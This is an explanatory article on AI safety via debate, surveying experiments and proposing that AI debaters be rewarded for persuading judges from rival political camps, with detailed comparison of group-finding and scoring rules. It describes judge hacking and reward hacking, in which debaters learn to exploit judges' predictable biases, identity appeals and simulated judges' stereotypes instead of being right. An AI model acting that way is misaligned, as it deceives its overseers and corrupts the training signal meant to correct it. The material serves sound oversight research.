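# Scoring AI Debaters by Whether They Persuade Judges from Rival Political Camps

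## AI debate, partisan judges and the idea of scoring across camps

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which receives the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI. They worried that people can train a system by grading its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. A system that knows more than its graders will eventually give answers with flaws they miss. A second system of equal ability, rewarded for finding those flaws, might point them out.

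AI debate depends on the judge, and on political questions the judge usually belongs to a side. A debater may find it easier to sound like that side than to give good reasons. One suggested remedy is to reward a debater only when it persuades judges from rival political camps. This rule might lead debaters to make better arguments, but it might also lead them to appeal to prejudices that both camps share or to take positions too bland for anyone to reject.

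### How the debate game works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who won under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one debater gains, the other loses. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its opening answer, which it has learned to choose because that answer tends to survive attack.

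Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because the judge sees only the line of argument that the two sides think decides the question, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. The paper uses complexity theory to explain why this is appealing in theory. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can handle the class of problems called NP, but by watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The paper offers this as an analogy and does not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

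The practical case rests on a simpler claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both debaters may tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. But the claim is empirical and may hold for only some subjects.

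The 2018 paper tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. An honest debater and a lying debater each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels picked by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These gains are large, but the setting favored the honest debater because debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

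To measure what the opponent contributes, later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let AI experts read a story that the judge could not see. In debate, two experts argued for different answers to a comprehension question. In consultancy, one expert argued for one of the two answers while the judge asked questions. Experimenters typically have the consultancy expert argue each side in turn, so a judge who always trusts the expert is right half the time.

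Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with consultancy on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited people so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Having an opponent therefore helped, although people who had read a debate still did only slightly better than chance. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges, and some models got worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a similar comparison in domains with verifiable answers. Carro and colleagues interpret that work as showing that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers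 from wrong ones better than the judge can.

### A question with no answer key

Each of those experiments had a known right answer, but whether a city should send medical teams instead of police to mental-health calls is only partly a factual question. The city can measure injuries, costs and response times under each arrangement. The answer also depends on values, including how much public order matters relative to care for a person in crisis and how much trust the police deserve. Two people could agree on every measurement and still vote differently, because data can't determine how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury.

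Suppose the judges come from two camps, groups whose members share a political identity and usually disagree with the other group. Most of camp L leans toward medical teams and most of camp R leans toward police. A debater arguing for medical teams before an L judge might say, "People like us have always known what happens when police meet the vulnerable. The only ones fighting this plan are those who cheer anything in a uniform." A debater arguing for police before an R judge might say, "The activists behind this plan have sneered at officers for years. Nobody who stands with law enforcement should hand them a win." Both are identity appeals, arguments that work by invoking the judge's group membership and give no reason that bears on the question, such as evidence about injuries, cost or response time.

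A third invented statement could persuade judges in both camps: "An officer who sits for hours in an emergency department with a patient is not answering burglary calls. A medical team can take over that wait, and the patient gets treatment sooner." It gives R judges a reason about order and L judges a reason about care. The opponent can also challenge it by asking how often the medics end up calling the police anyway, so that the city pays for two crews. The inventors of debate hoped for exchanges of this kind.

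Irving and colleagues remark that one can easily doubt that debate works for complex moral questions while believing that it works for telling a cat from a dog. They also discuss belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Later the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds outside easily fact-checkable statements, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are. Political questions are a hard case on both counts. If a judge's camp predicts the verdict before the debate starts, the verdict carries little information about the arguments, and debaters trained on it learn mostly about the judges. This can happen without the debaters knowing who is judging, because over thousands of debates the reward would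 favour whatever phrases the usual judges like.

Adding more judges can make pandering to the larger camp more likely to succeed. The 2018 paper's first listed remedy for belief bias is a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, which makes sense when judges err independently. But suppose 70% of the judge pool belongs to camp L, and an identity appeal wins over every L judge and no R judge. The appeal succeeds 70% of the time with one random judge and about 84% of the time with a majority vote of five.

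### Judge hacking and the location of errors

Researchers call these problems judge hacking. A debater wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. This happened on a small scale in the original digit experiment. The classifier's mistakes were scattered over many digits when it saw random pixels, but when a liar was choosing pixels, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because the classifier readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Debate reduced the total number of errors, but the remaining errors were ones a liar could steer the classifier toward.

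Training makes the steering systematic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and found that adding a debate opponent reduced the hacking that appeared without one. But they regard hacking the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the designers restrict the players. The restriction that worked for them was a word limit, which they tested at up to 150 words, but a critic with so few words cannot always explain a subtle error. They add that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently. If anything, political debates may be worse, since a slogan fits easily into 150 words and an explanation of a cost estimate may not.

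How bad the problem is depends on how a judge's errors are distributed. Irving discussed this in a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Theoretical models of debate start from a long computation that would reach a safe answer by asking a human a great many small questions. Running it in full would be impractical, so debate is used as a shortcut that asks the human only a few of them. Random errors do limited damage because the computation can ask again, but repeating a question doesn't fix a systematic error. Irving therefore proposes an assumption that a protocol might be able to tolerate, which is that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

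He then sketches a matching protocol in which Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of questions and overwrite the human's answers to them. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such tampering. An honest argument would pass if it rests on many independent supports, but might fail if it depends on a single human judgment.

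The post itself points out a problem with measuring human error as a "fraction of questions". People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer the argument toward the unusual questions where most of those errors occur, and there the human may be wrong nearly every time. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no ground truth. One reply suggested paying for more careful answers from larger expert teams. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though its proposer admitted that this "isn't amazing".

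Partisan judges fit this picture only in part, because their errors are common but predictable. If two camps of equal size give opposite answers to a factual question, at least one camp is wrong, so a randomly chosen judge has at least a 50% chance of being wrong, and debaters have a strong incentive to raise such questions. But a judge's camp is a good guide to where the errors are. Irving's assumption covers only errors in unknown places and leaves the rest to other methods. Scoring across camps could be one of those methods, at least where the two camps err in opposite directions.

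"Error" may be the wrong word for the part of the ambulance-or-police question that concerns values. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda on human supervision, explicitly assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if no rater can see it immediately. That assumption suits the injury figures, but it is much less clear that it suits a choice between order and care, where a judge panel can at most establish which reasons people with different priorities accept.

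### From juries to a cross-camp score

In 2026 Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata issued *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a call for solutions to judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the call shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce the risk. They say it leaves open how a jury should use its members' confidence, how diverse it must be, whether its members should talk to one another, and whether it should include both people and AI models. They also say it warns that adding jurors does not help when the jurors share a bias.

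Carro and colleagues then tested some of these designs. With human judges, a vote weighted by confidence did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, although the researchers calculated this by regrouping judgments they had already collected from individuals. With AI judges, discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas (58.3% to 64.3%) but did not help panels of identical models. Because the mixed panels varied both model and persona, it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. The strongest result against requiring judges to agree is that accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three identical AI judges had to reach consensus by discussion. Much of that loss came from panels in which a correct majority gave in.

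A cross-camp score requires a different kind of agreement, which judges can reach without talking to each other. Each camp gives its verdicts separately, and the debater scores high only if it persuades judges in both. In the running example, a debater who wins every L judge but loses every R judge with a jibe about uniforms scores little or nothing. The point about officers stuck in emergency departments scores better because it has a chance of persuading both camps. One source of the idea is crowd fact-checking, above all Community Notes on X, which publishes a user's note on a post when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The other is research on consensus statements, which are texts written to win approval from a group whose members hold different views.

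This approach is generally called bridging. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses the word broadly, for any process that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. The narrower sense relevant to debate is ranking or selecting items by approval from people who otherwise disagree. The paper's simplest example is a social media feed whose users belong to two parties. A feed that ranks by engagement shows a user whatever similar users liked, even if the other party hated it. A bridging feed puts the post that both parties liked at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom.

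A scoring method that works for social media feeds may not work for debates. Ovadya and Thorburn want to make conflict more constructive, and a post can do that without being true, whereas debate is meant to find right answers. A feed also chooses among posts that people wrote for many different reasons, while a debater is trained to raise its score and will adapt to the scoring over many thousands of rounds.

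No published experiment appears to have tested the proposal by training AI debaters on a cross-camp score. The jury experiments just described come closest, but their human and AI judges differed in their beliefs about scientific and technological topics, with no political identity involved. The panels pooled votes or deliberated, and no rule required separate approval from each side. The debaters also weren't trained on the verdicts, so they could not learn how to beat the panel. The evidence comes mainly from fact-checking notes, consensus statements and debates before divided judges, and applying it to trained debaters is extrapolation.

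## Choosing the rival groups of judges

A designer has to decide which judges belong to which camp before computing a cross-camp score. Party is the obvious choice, but judges of the ambulance-or-police question also differ in where they live and what dealings they have had with the police. The arguments a debater learns will depend on which of these divides it is trained to win across.

Suppose a panel splits evenly in three ways: by party, by whether a judge has ever been present when police answered a mental-health call, and by whether the judge lives in the city or the suburbs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the traits are independent, so the suburbs have as many L judges as the city does. The judges hear four arguments for medical teams, with these invented approval rates:

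| Argument for medical teams | L / R | Seen such a call / not | City / suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers lose hours waiting in emergency departments | 60% / 60% | 40% / 80% | 80% / 40% |
| Teams from local clinics already know the patients | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 80% / 40% |
| Nurses have far more training in mental illness | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| The plan's opponents "cheer anything in a uniform" | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

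The first argument is less persuasive in the suburbs, where officers have fewer calls waiting, and among people who saw police handle a crisis badly and don't much care what else the officers could be doing. The clinic argument doesn't persuade R judges who distrust public clinics or suburban judges who don't live near one. Some R judges take the training argument as an insult to officers, and people who have never watched such a call may assume officers can handle one.

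Each argument's score is its approval in the less approving camp. The emergency-department argument wins under the party split, the clinic argument under the split by experience, and the training argument under the city–suburb split. All three give reasons. The jibe about uniforms is more worrying, because a split only suppresses an identity appeal if it separates the people the appeal flatters from the people it insults. The party split does this, and the jibe comes last with 10%. Under either of the other splits, each camp is half L, so the jibe scores 50% and beats two of those three arguments without persuading anyone across the party line.

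### Party labels and prior beliefs

The simplest method is to ask judges which party they support. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish ideological polarisation, which is disagreement over policy, from affective polarisation, which is emotional dislike of the other party. Identity appeals mostly exploit this dislike, and a party label probably tracks it better than a list of policy opinions does. The label is also practical because judges give it before the debate starts, debaters can't change it, and outsiders can understand how the designer drew the camps.

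Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, also named their groups in advance, though these were national rather than partisan. They ran a dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024 on Remesh, a platform where participants write statements and vote on one another's. Because everyone could recognise the groups, each side could check that the other had no hidden way to tilt the result.

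But party is a crude label. An R voter married to a police officer and an R voter who distrusts all armed officials may have little in common on this question. Judges can also misreport their party, and someone who wants to block arguments for medical teams has a reason to claim to belong to the camp where one more "no" will count most. Debaters can also appeal to an identity other than party. The argument "Nobody downtown should let commuters decide who answers our calls" could persuade city residents of both parties and so pass the party test.

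A designer could instead ask judges for their view on the exact question before the debate. Carro and colleagues did something similar when they balanced their sample by prior belief. This guarantees that the camps disagree about the question, and it works when party is irrelevant to it. However, it screens out partisan appeals less well. Suppose 80% of L judges and 20% of R judges lean toward medical teams at the start. The jibe about uniforms then wins 74% of the medical-leaning camp and 26% of the police-leaning camp. Its score rises from 10% to 26% because one in five members of the police-leaning camp is an L judge, and most L judges enjoy the jibe. The designer also has to redraw the camps for every question, and people with no opinion yet, who may be the most open to argument, belong to neither camp.

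### Camps found in voting patterns

Other methods let the camps emerge from how people vote. The best-known example is Polis, an open-source consultation platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing. Participants submit short statements on a topic, and other participants agree, disagree or pass. The result is a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes three steps that turn this table into groups:

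1. Polis fills in the missing votes. Few people vote on everything, so the software replaces each blank with the average vote on that statement.
2. It projects the people onto two dimensions. With 100 statements, each person is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A standard method called principal component analysis finds the flat plane that lies closest to all the points, measured by the sum of squared distances, and moves each person to the nearest spot on that plane.
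3. It clusters the people on the plane. An algorithm called k-means looks for *k* centres and assigns each person to the nearest one, so as to make the total squared distance between people and their centres as small as possible.

K-means clustering requires the designer to set the number of clusters, *k*. According to the Computational Democracy Project's documentation, Polis chooses *k* using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group.

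To use this method for debate, a designer could have judges vote on fifty statements about policing, health care and public spending before they see any arguments. The clusters might reveal a divide the designer hadn't thought to ask about, such as one between people who trust hospitals and people who don't. The method also works when the designer knows little about a country's parties.

Grossi objects to each step. Filling in blanks attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far from that person's views. The Computational Democracy Project calls k-means "very old and simple" and admits that it can find only a limited range of patterns, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret.

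Instability matters more if the clusters determine a reward. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. Polis always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it will split a panel even if the panel has no real divide. It reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations with a recorded number. Each time Polis updates the groups, it starts from the previous grouping, so the final result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, and in 33 of those it went up. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed groups are better, but a designer who used Polis's groups unchanged would be rewarding debaters partly for the order in which the judges voted. Clustering the judges once, before training, and then freezing the groups would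 avoid this.

Even frozen groups depend on the choice of statements, because the clusters can only reflect disagreements that appear in the statements. In Gelauff's data, the organiser of a typical conversation wrote 23 statements before it opened, and organisers could also reject statements that participants submitted. If forty of the fifty statements on the judges' questionnaire concern street crime, the camps will mostly be divided by their views on street crime.

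Even complete data can produce odd clusters. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) applied their own version of the Polis method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of. Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval, with supporters spread across the political range, but the method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates for cross-group support. Laguiller ranked first, with 43% approval from a much more concentrated set of voters. The researchers attribute these rankings to the particular clusters the method found.

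### Splitting the panel on every other statement

Blair and colleagues conclude that no single division into groups is good enough. To score a statement *x*, they propose splitting people by whether they approve of another statement *y* and measuring how well *x* does in each of the two groups. They then repeat this with each of the remaining statements as *y* and average the results.

They give an example with six voters. Four approve of *x* and two approve of *y*, including one who approves of both. The approval rate of *x* is one half among the two supporters of *y* and three quarters among the other four voters. Taking the lower rate gives *x* a score of one half on this split, although they also study other ways to combine the two rates.

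In the ambulance-or-police table, averaging the lower approval rate over the three splits gives about 47% for each of the three reasons and about 37% for the jibe about uniforms. This correctly ranks the reasons above the jibe, even if the designer doesn't know in advance that party is the divide that matters. In the French data, both measures that Blair and colleagues recommend rank Bayrou first.

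Averaging over many splits also works better when votes are missing. Blair and colleagues deleted votes at random from the French data and compared each method's ranking with its ranking on complete data. The Polis method got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained, while their measures stayed close to the original. They then simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show people. With few votes left, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking on complete data. A typical Polis dataset in the library they used contains only 15.5% of the possible votes. A debate designer can avoid this problem by paying a panel to answer every question on a fixed list.

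The choice of method also changed the winning statement in a real policy discussion, a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The measure that averages the lower approval rate picked a statement that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage, while the Polis method picked a warning that customers would have to pay more. The two methods differ in how they combine approvals as well as in how they draw groups, so the groups may not explain the whole difference.

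The weakness of this proposal is that its results depend on the pool of statements. Blair and colleagues say the statements must be a meaningful guide to how opinion divides, and they suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic remarks. For example, suppose the pool for the invented table contains six statements that divide judges by city and suburb for every one that divides them by party. The average for the jibe rises to about 44%, while the averages for the emergency-department and clinic arguments fall to about 43% and 40%. The jibe, an identity appeal, now beats two of the three reasons, although no judge has changed a verdict.

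If the designer grouped judges by their verdicts on earlier debates, the debaters' own arguments would help determine the camps. Debaters might learn to exploit this by making arguments that split people along other lines and so obscure the party divide. A fixed questionnaire that the debaters can't influence would be much safer. For debates on partisan questions, the safest starting point is probably a party split set before training, with averaged splits as a second measure to catch appeals to identities other than party.

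### How many camps, and who sits in them

Konya and colleagues used three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Having only an Israeli and a Palestinian group would have marginalised Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either.

Political independents pose a similar problem for a debate panel, and they are harder to turn into a camp because they may share nothing except their lack of a party. Assigning each independent to the nearest camp blurs the divide, but leaving them out means debaters learn nothing from the people least swayed by party loyalty. Polis does some of both, since it groups nearly everyone who casts at least seven votes and mostly ignores people who cast fewer. Splitting judges by their opinions on each of the other statements avoids the problem, because a judge only needs to have an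 opinion on each one.

Adding camps protects more people, but it also makes good arguments more likely to fail by accident. Konya and colleagues worried about this when they looked for statements with high support in every demographic group. If the groups include divisions by age, gender and religiosity, one low and possibly mistaken estimate for a subgroup can rule out a statement that has support on both sides of the main conflict. They added a second selection method to recover such statements. The effect is large on small panels. Suppose an argument would persuade 60% of every camp in the long run, and the panel has ten judges from each camp. The chance that at least one camp gives the argument fewer than five votes is about 30% with two camps and about 66% with six.

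Designers also have to decide whether a small camp counts as much as a large one. Konya and colleagues expected unequal turnout and didn't want to turn anyone away, so they calculated support within each group first and then took the lowest figure or the plain average, which kept group size from affecting the result. Equal weight removes the advantage of pandering to the larger camp, but it also gives every faction a reason to demand its own camp. If the 3% of residents who want to abolish the police entirely became a third camp, they could veto any argument that leaves officers a role. A minimum size for camps would limit this, but choosing the minimum is a political decision about which minorities deserve a veto.

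The judges chosen to represent a camp may not be typical of it. The Israeli–Palestinian dialogue produced joint demands to world leaders that at least 90% of participants on each side supported. Konya and colleagues warn against reading this as the view of the two populations, because the roughly 120 participants were all civil society peacebuilders. People who have already chosen to work with the other side will reach agreement more easily than their neighbours would. Party activists could bias a panel in the opposite direction, since they know the standard arguments and may punish any debater who concedes a point, but they may also be better at spotting coded insults. If the reward is meant to reflect what ordinary supporters of each party find convincing, a random sample of those supporters is the better choice for training, and activists could help review the transcripts.

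Camps also go out of date. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) groups people who gave feedback on the police budget in Austin, Texas, separately for 2020 and 2021. As the title suggests, when answers differ between two years, people may have changed their minds or different people may have responded. Both can happen with a judge panel. Polis clusters come from votes on one conversation's statements, so they can't simply be reused in another country or year. Party labels can be reused within a country, but the same label may come to cover different views on policing. A designer who reuses old camps should at least ask the new judges some of the old questions and check that the camps still disagree where they used to.

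### Simulated members of a camp

Training a debater takes many thousands of verdicts, so designers will want AI models to stand in for at least some human judges. Several generations of language models ago, Gordon, Patel and colleagues built an early system of this kind to decide whether online comments were toxic (*Jury Learning*, 2022). The designer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups, and can also specify political affiliation if the dataset records it. The system then picks people from its training data who fit each seat, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many different juries of the same composition.

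Jury Learning models individuals because members of a group often disagree. A model of "the typical R voter" could not distinguish a camp whose members are all lukewarm about an argument from one that is evenly split over it. The system can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by including religious groups when a comment is about religion.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for a system that classifies comments by simulating jurors' ratings. The moderators' juries gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their representation in the original dataset and changed 14% of the system's classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled ratings. But a rating of a short comment is easier to predict than a reaction to a long debate, and nobody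 had optimized the comments to fool the simulated jurors.

A cheaper method is to tell a language model to judge as an L or R voter would. This needs no record of how real voters judged anything, but its main weakness is that, without such a record, the model may judge according to a stereotype. It might reject every argument that mentions police reform when real R voters are divided, or accept an appeal to "those who stand with law enforcement" that many of them would find patronising. The debaters would then learn to persuade stereotypes of the two camps instead of real voters.

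Matching a camp's survey opinions isn't enough to rule this out, because the reward depends on how judges respond to arguments. Carro and colleagues didn't test partisan role-play, but in their experiments debate helped human judges more reliably than AI judges, which shows that people and models can react differently to the same kind of debate.

A designer could check simulated judges by having real members of each camp judge a few hundred of the same debates. The comparison should cover changes of mind as well as final verdicts, and it should treat debates with identity appeals separately. It should also report each camp's results separately, since 80% agreement overall could mean 95% for L and 65% for R. The designer would need to repeat the check during training, because debaters rewarded by simulated judges will drift toward whatever arguments persuade those judges, including arguments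 that don't persuade real members of the camps.

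## Combining approval from known groups

In the ambulance-or-police table, each argument's score was its approval in the less approving camp. Other rules can pick a different winner from the same verdicts. Suppose for now that we know which camp each judge belongs to, and that each judge either approves or rejects an argument. Let *a* be the share of L judges who approve, *b* the share of R judges who approve, and *w* the share of the panel that belongs to camp L.

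### Pooling the judges or averaging the camps

The simplest score is the share of all judges who approve, *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. Under a pooled majority rule, an argument passes if this share is above one half. On a panel of 70 L judges and 30 R judges, the jibe about uniforms gets 66 approvals, from 90% of L and 10% of R. The emergency-department argument gets only 60, from 60% of each camp.

The equal-weight average, (*a* + *b*)/2, removes the larger camp's advantage. The jibe drops to 50% and the emergency-department argument stays at 60%. Konya and colleagues applied the same idea to rankings in their Israeli–Palestinian dialogue. Participants ranked the final statements, and a statement earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers averaged the points within each of their three groups and then averaged the three results.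 A debate designer could do this if judges rank several arguments instead of voting on each one.

Averaging still lets enthusiasm in one camp make up for rejection in the other. A debater gains as much by raising L approval from 80% to 90% as by raising R approval from 10% to 20%. If sharper insults are the easier way to gain ten points, the debater will learn to produce them.

### Multiplying the approval rates

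Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates. With two camps the score is *ab*, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen L judge and a randomly chosen R judge both approve. The jibe scores 0.09 and the emergency-department argument 0.36. When L approval is 90% and R approval is 10%, one more point of R approval raises the score nine times as much as one more point of L approval, so the debater has a strong reason to try to persuade the camp it has offended.

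*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), which describes the platform, presents multiplying the groups' approval rates as a way to protect minority dissent. The paper estimates each group's rate as (approvals + 1)/(votes + 2), so a group that hasn't voted counts as 50%, and three approvals from three people count as 80%. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* adds that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even when every other group supports it unanimously. For example, three groups with approval rates of 75% give a score of 0.42, while rates of 100%, 100% and 10% give 0.10.

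The product shrinks as the number of camps grows. 75% approval from every camp scores 0.56 with two camps and 0.24 with five. The ranking within one conversation doesn't change, but a debater trained on panels with different numbers of camps would score lower for equally persuasive arguments when the panel had more camps. Taking the square root with two camps, the cube root with three and so on would fix this.

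### Taking the lowest rate

The minimum rule, min(*a*, *b*), comes from Remesh. It's the easiest cross-camp score to explain, because a score of 70% means at least 70% of every camp approved. A debater's score doesn't rise if it only persuades more of the camp that already likes its argument better.

The minimum and the product can rank arguments differently. An argument with 50% approval in both camps has a minimum of 0.50 and a product of 0.25, while one with 90% and 40% has a lower minimum, 0.40, but a higher product, 0.36. The two rules seem to disagree fairly little on real statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used the minimum on data from Polis and found that it closely tracked both the product and a third score, *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is high when both camps mostly approve or both mostly reject. That third score would make a bad reward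 because it also reaches its maximum when every judge rejects the argument. Scores that agree on statements written by ordinary participants may diverge once debaters are trained to maximise one of them.

A high rank also doesn't guarantee broad support. If the highest minimum approval in a set of arguments is 30%, most of at least one camp rejected the winner. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that statements chosen this way can seem to represent the whole group when they don't.

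### Equal rates or equal numbers

Blair and colleagues use a small example to show that the product and the minimum reflect different ideas of even support. The example has 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and 60 of them approve of a statement. The question is which split of those 60 approvals between the groups gives the highest score.

| Spread of the 60 approvals | Approval rates | Minimum | Product |
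|---|---|---|---|
| 42 from the large group, 18 from the small | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30 from each group | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, because any other split of the same 60 approvals puts one group below 60%. The product is highest when the same number of people approve in each group, because it is proportional to the number of possible pairs with one approver from each group. Equal rates give 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, and equal numbers give 30 × 30 = 900. Blair and colleagues call the ideal of equal rates "proportionality" and the ideal of equal numbers "connectivity".

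The choice between the product and minimum rules matters to a minority camp when a debater can persuade only a fixed number of judges. Suppose camp L has 70 judges, camp R has 30, and the debater starts with 60% approval in both. One more R judge raises the product by 0.020, while one more L judge raises it by about 0.009. If all judges are equally hard to persuade, the debater maximises the product by tailoring its case to R until all 30 R judges approve, even though 40 of the 70 L judges then reject it. The product rule can therefore give a small camp much more influence than a veto would. Under the minimum rule, neglecting either camp would lower the debater's score.

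A designer can avoid this problem by recruiting equal numbers of judges from each camp. With 50 judges on each side and 60 approvals in total, both rules give their highest score when 30 approvals come from each side. The problem returns if the designer splits the panel by votes on many other statements, because those splits produce groups of many different sizes.

### Between the average and the minimum

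Blair and colleagues also study a family of scores called *p*-means, which run from the average to the minimum. The formula is

(*w* · *a*ᵖ + (1 − *w*) · *b*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The formula raises each camp's approval rate to the power *p*, averages the results in proportion to the camps' sizes, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. At *p* = 1 this is the pooled share of approvals. As *p* falls, the lower rate counts for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, only the lower rate counts. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, where the geometric mean *a*ʷ*b*¹⁻ʷ replaces it (*a* and *b* are the two camps' approval rates, and *w* is the first camp's share of the judges). Blair and colleagues exclude values of *p* above 1, which would reward lopsided support.

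Here are the scores for two arguments from the running example if both camps have equal weight:

| *p* | Nurses have more training (80% L, 40% R) | Jibe about uniforms (90% L, 10% R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 60% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 57% | 30% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 53% | 18% |
| −10 | 43% | 11% |
| −∞ (minimum) | 40% | 10% |

The choice of *p* determines how much a gain in one camp's approval counts relative to the same gain in the other's. With equal weights and *a* above *b*, a small gain in R approval raises the score (*a*/*b*)^(1 − *p*) times as much as the same gain in L approval. For the training argument, that ratio is 1 at *p* = 1, 2 at *p* = 0, 4 at *p* = −1 and 2,048 at *p* = −10, where the score is effectively the lower of the two approval values.

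Blair and colleagues weight camps by size, so with *p* near 1 a large camp can outvote a small one almost as easily as in a pooled vote. A designer who wants camps of any size to have equal power should set *w* to one half. With size weights, the geometric mean and the product can also favour different outcomes. In the example with 70 and 30 voters, the weighted geometric mean is 0.60 when the camps approve at equal rates and 0.55 when equal numbers approve in each, so it favours equal rates, while the product favours equal numbers.

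Apart from a constant multiplier, the *p*-means are the only scores that meet three conditions. First, the score can be calculated by transforming each group's approval rate in the same way, averaging the results weighted by group size, and transforming that average. Second, multiplying both rates by some factor multiplies the score by the same factor. Third, for a given number of approvals, the score is highest when the groups approve at equal rates. A separate, shorter proof shows that the minimum is the only score that ranks statements as Remesh does and equals the common approval rate whenever both groups approve at the same rate.

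### Counting pairs of approvers who disagree elsewhere

Suppose a second panel of 100 has 50 voters in each group, and 30 people in each group approve of a statement. The product of the two approval rates is 0.36. It was 0.43 for the panel with unequal groups, although 30 people in each group approved there too. The products differ because all 40 disapprovers in the unequal panel were in the large group, while the equal panel has 20 in each group.

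Blair and colleagues see a case for either ranking. Opposition from people who otherwise disagree might be more worrying than opposition from one side, but a large bloc of like-minded, dissatisfied people might deserve a veto. Blair and colleagues don't settle the question, and the score they propose ignores the disapprovers' location.

Their measure, pairwise disagreement, looks at every pair of people who approve of a statement and adds up the fraction of statements on which each pair votes differently. The total is large when many people approve and those people disagree about many other statements. In their six-voter example, only one of the four people who approve of *x* also approves of *y*, so three pairs of approvers disagree about *y*. Six voters could produce at most nine such pairs, with three approvers on each side, so *x* scores 3/9, or one third.

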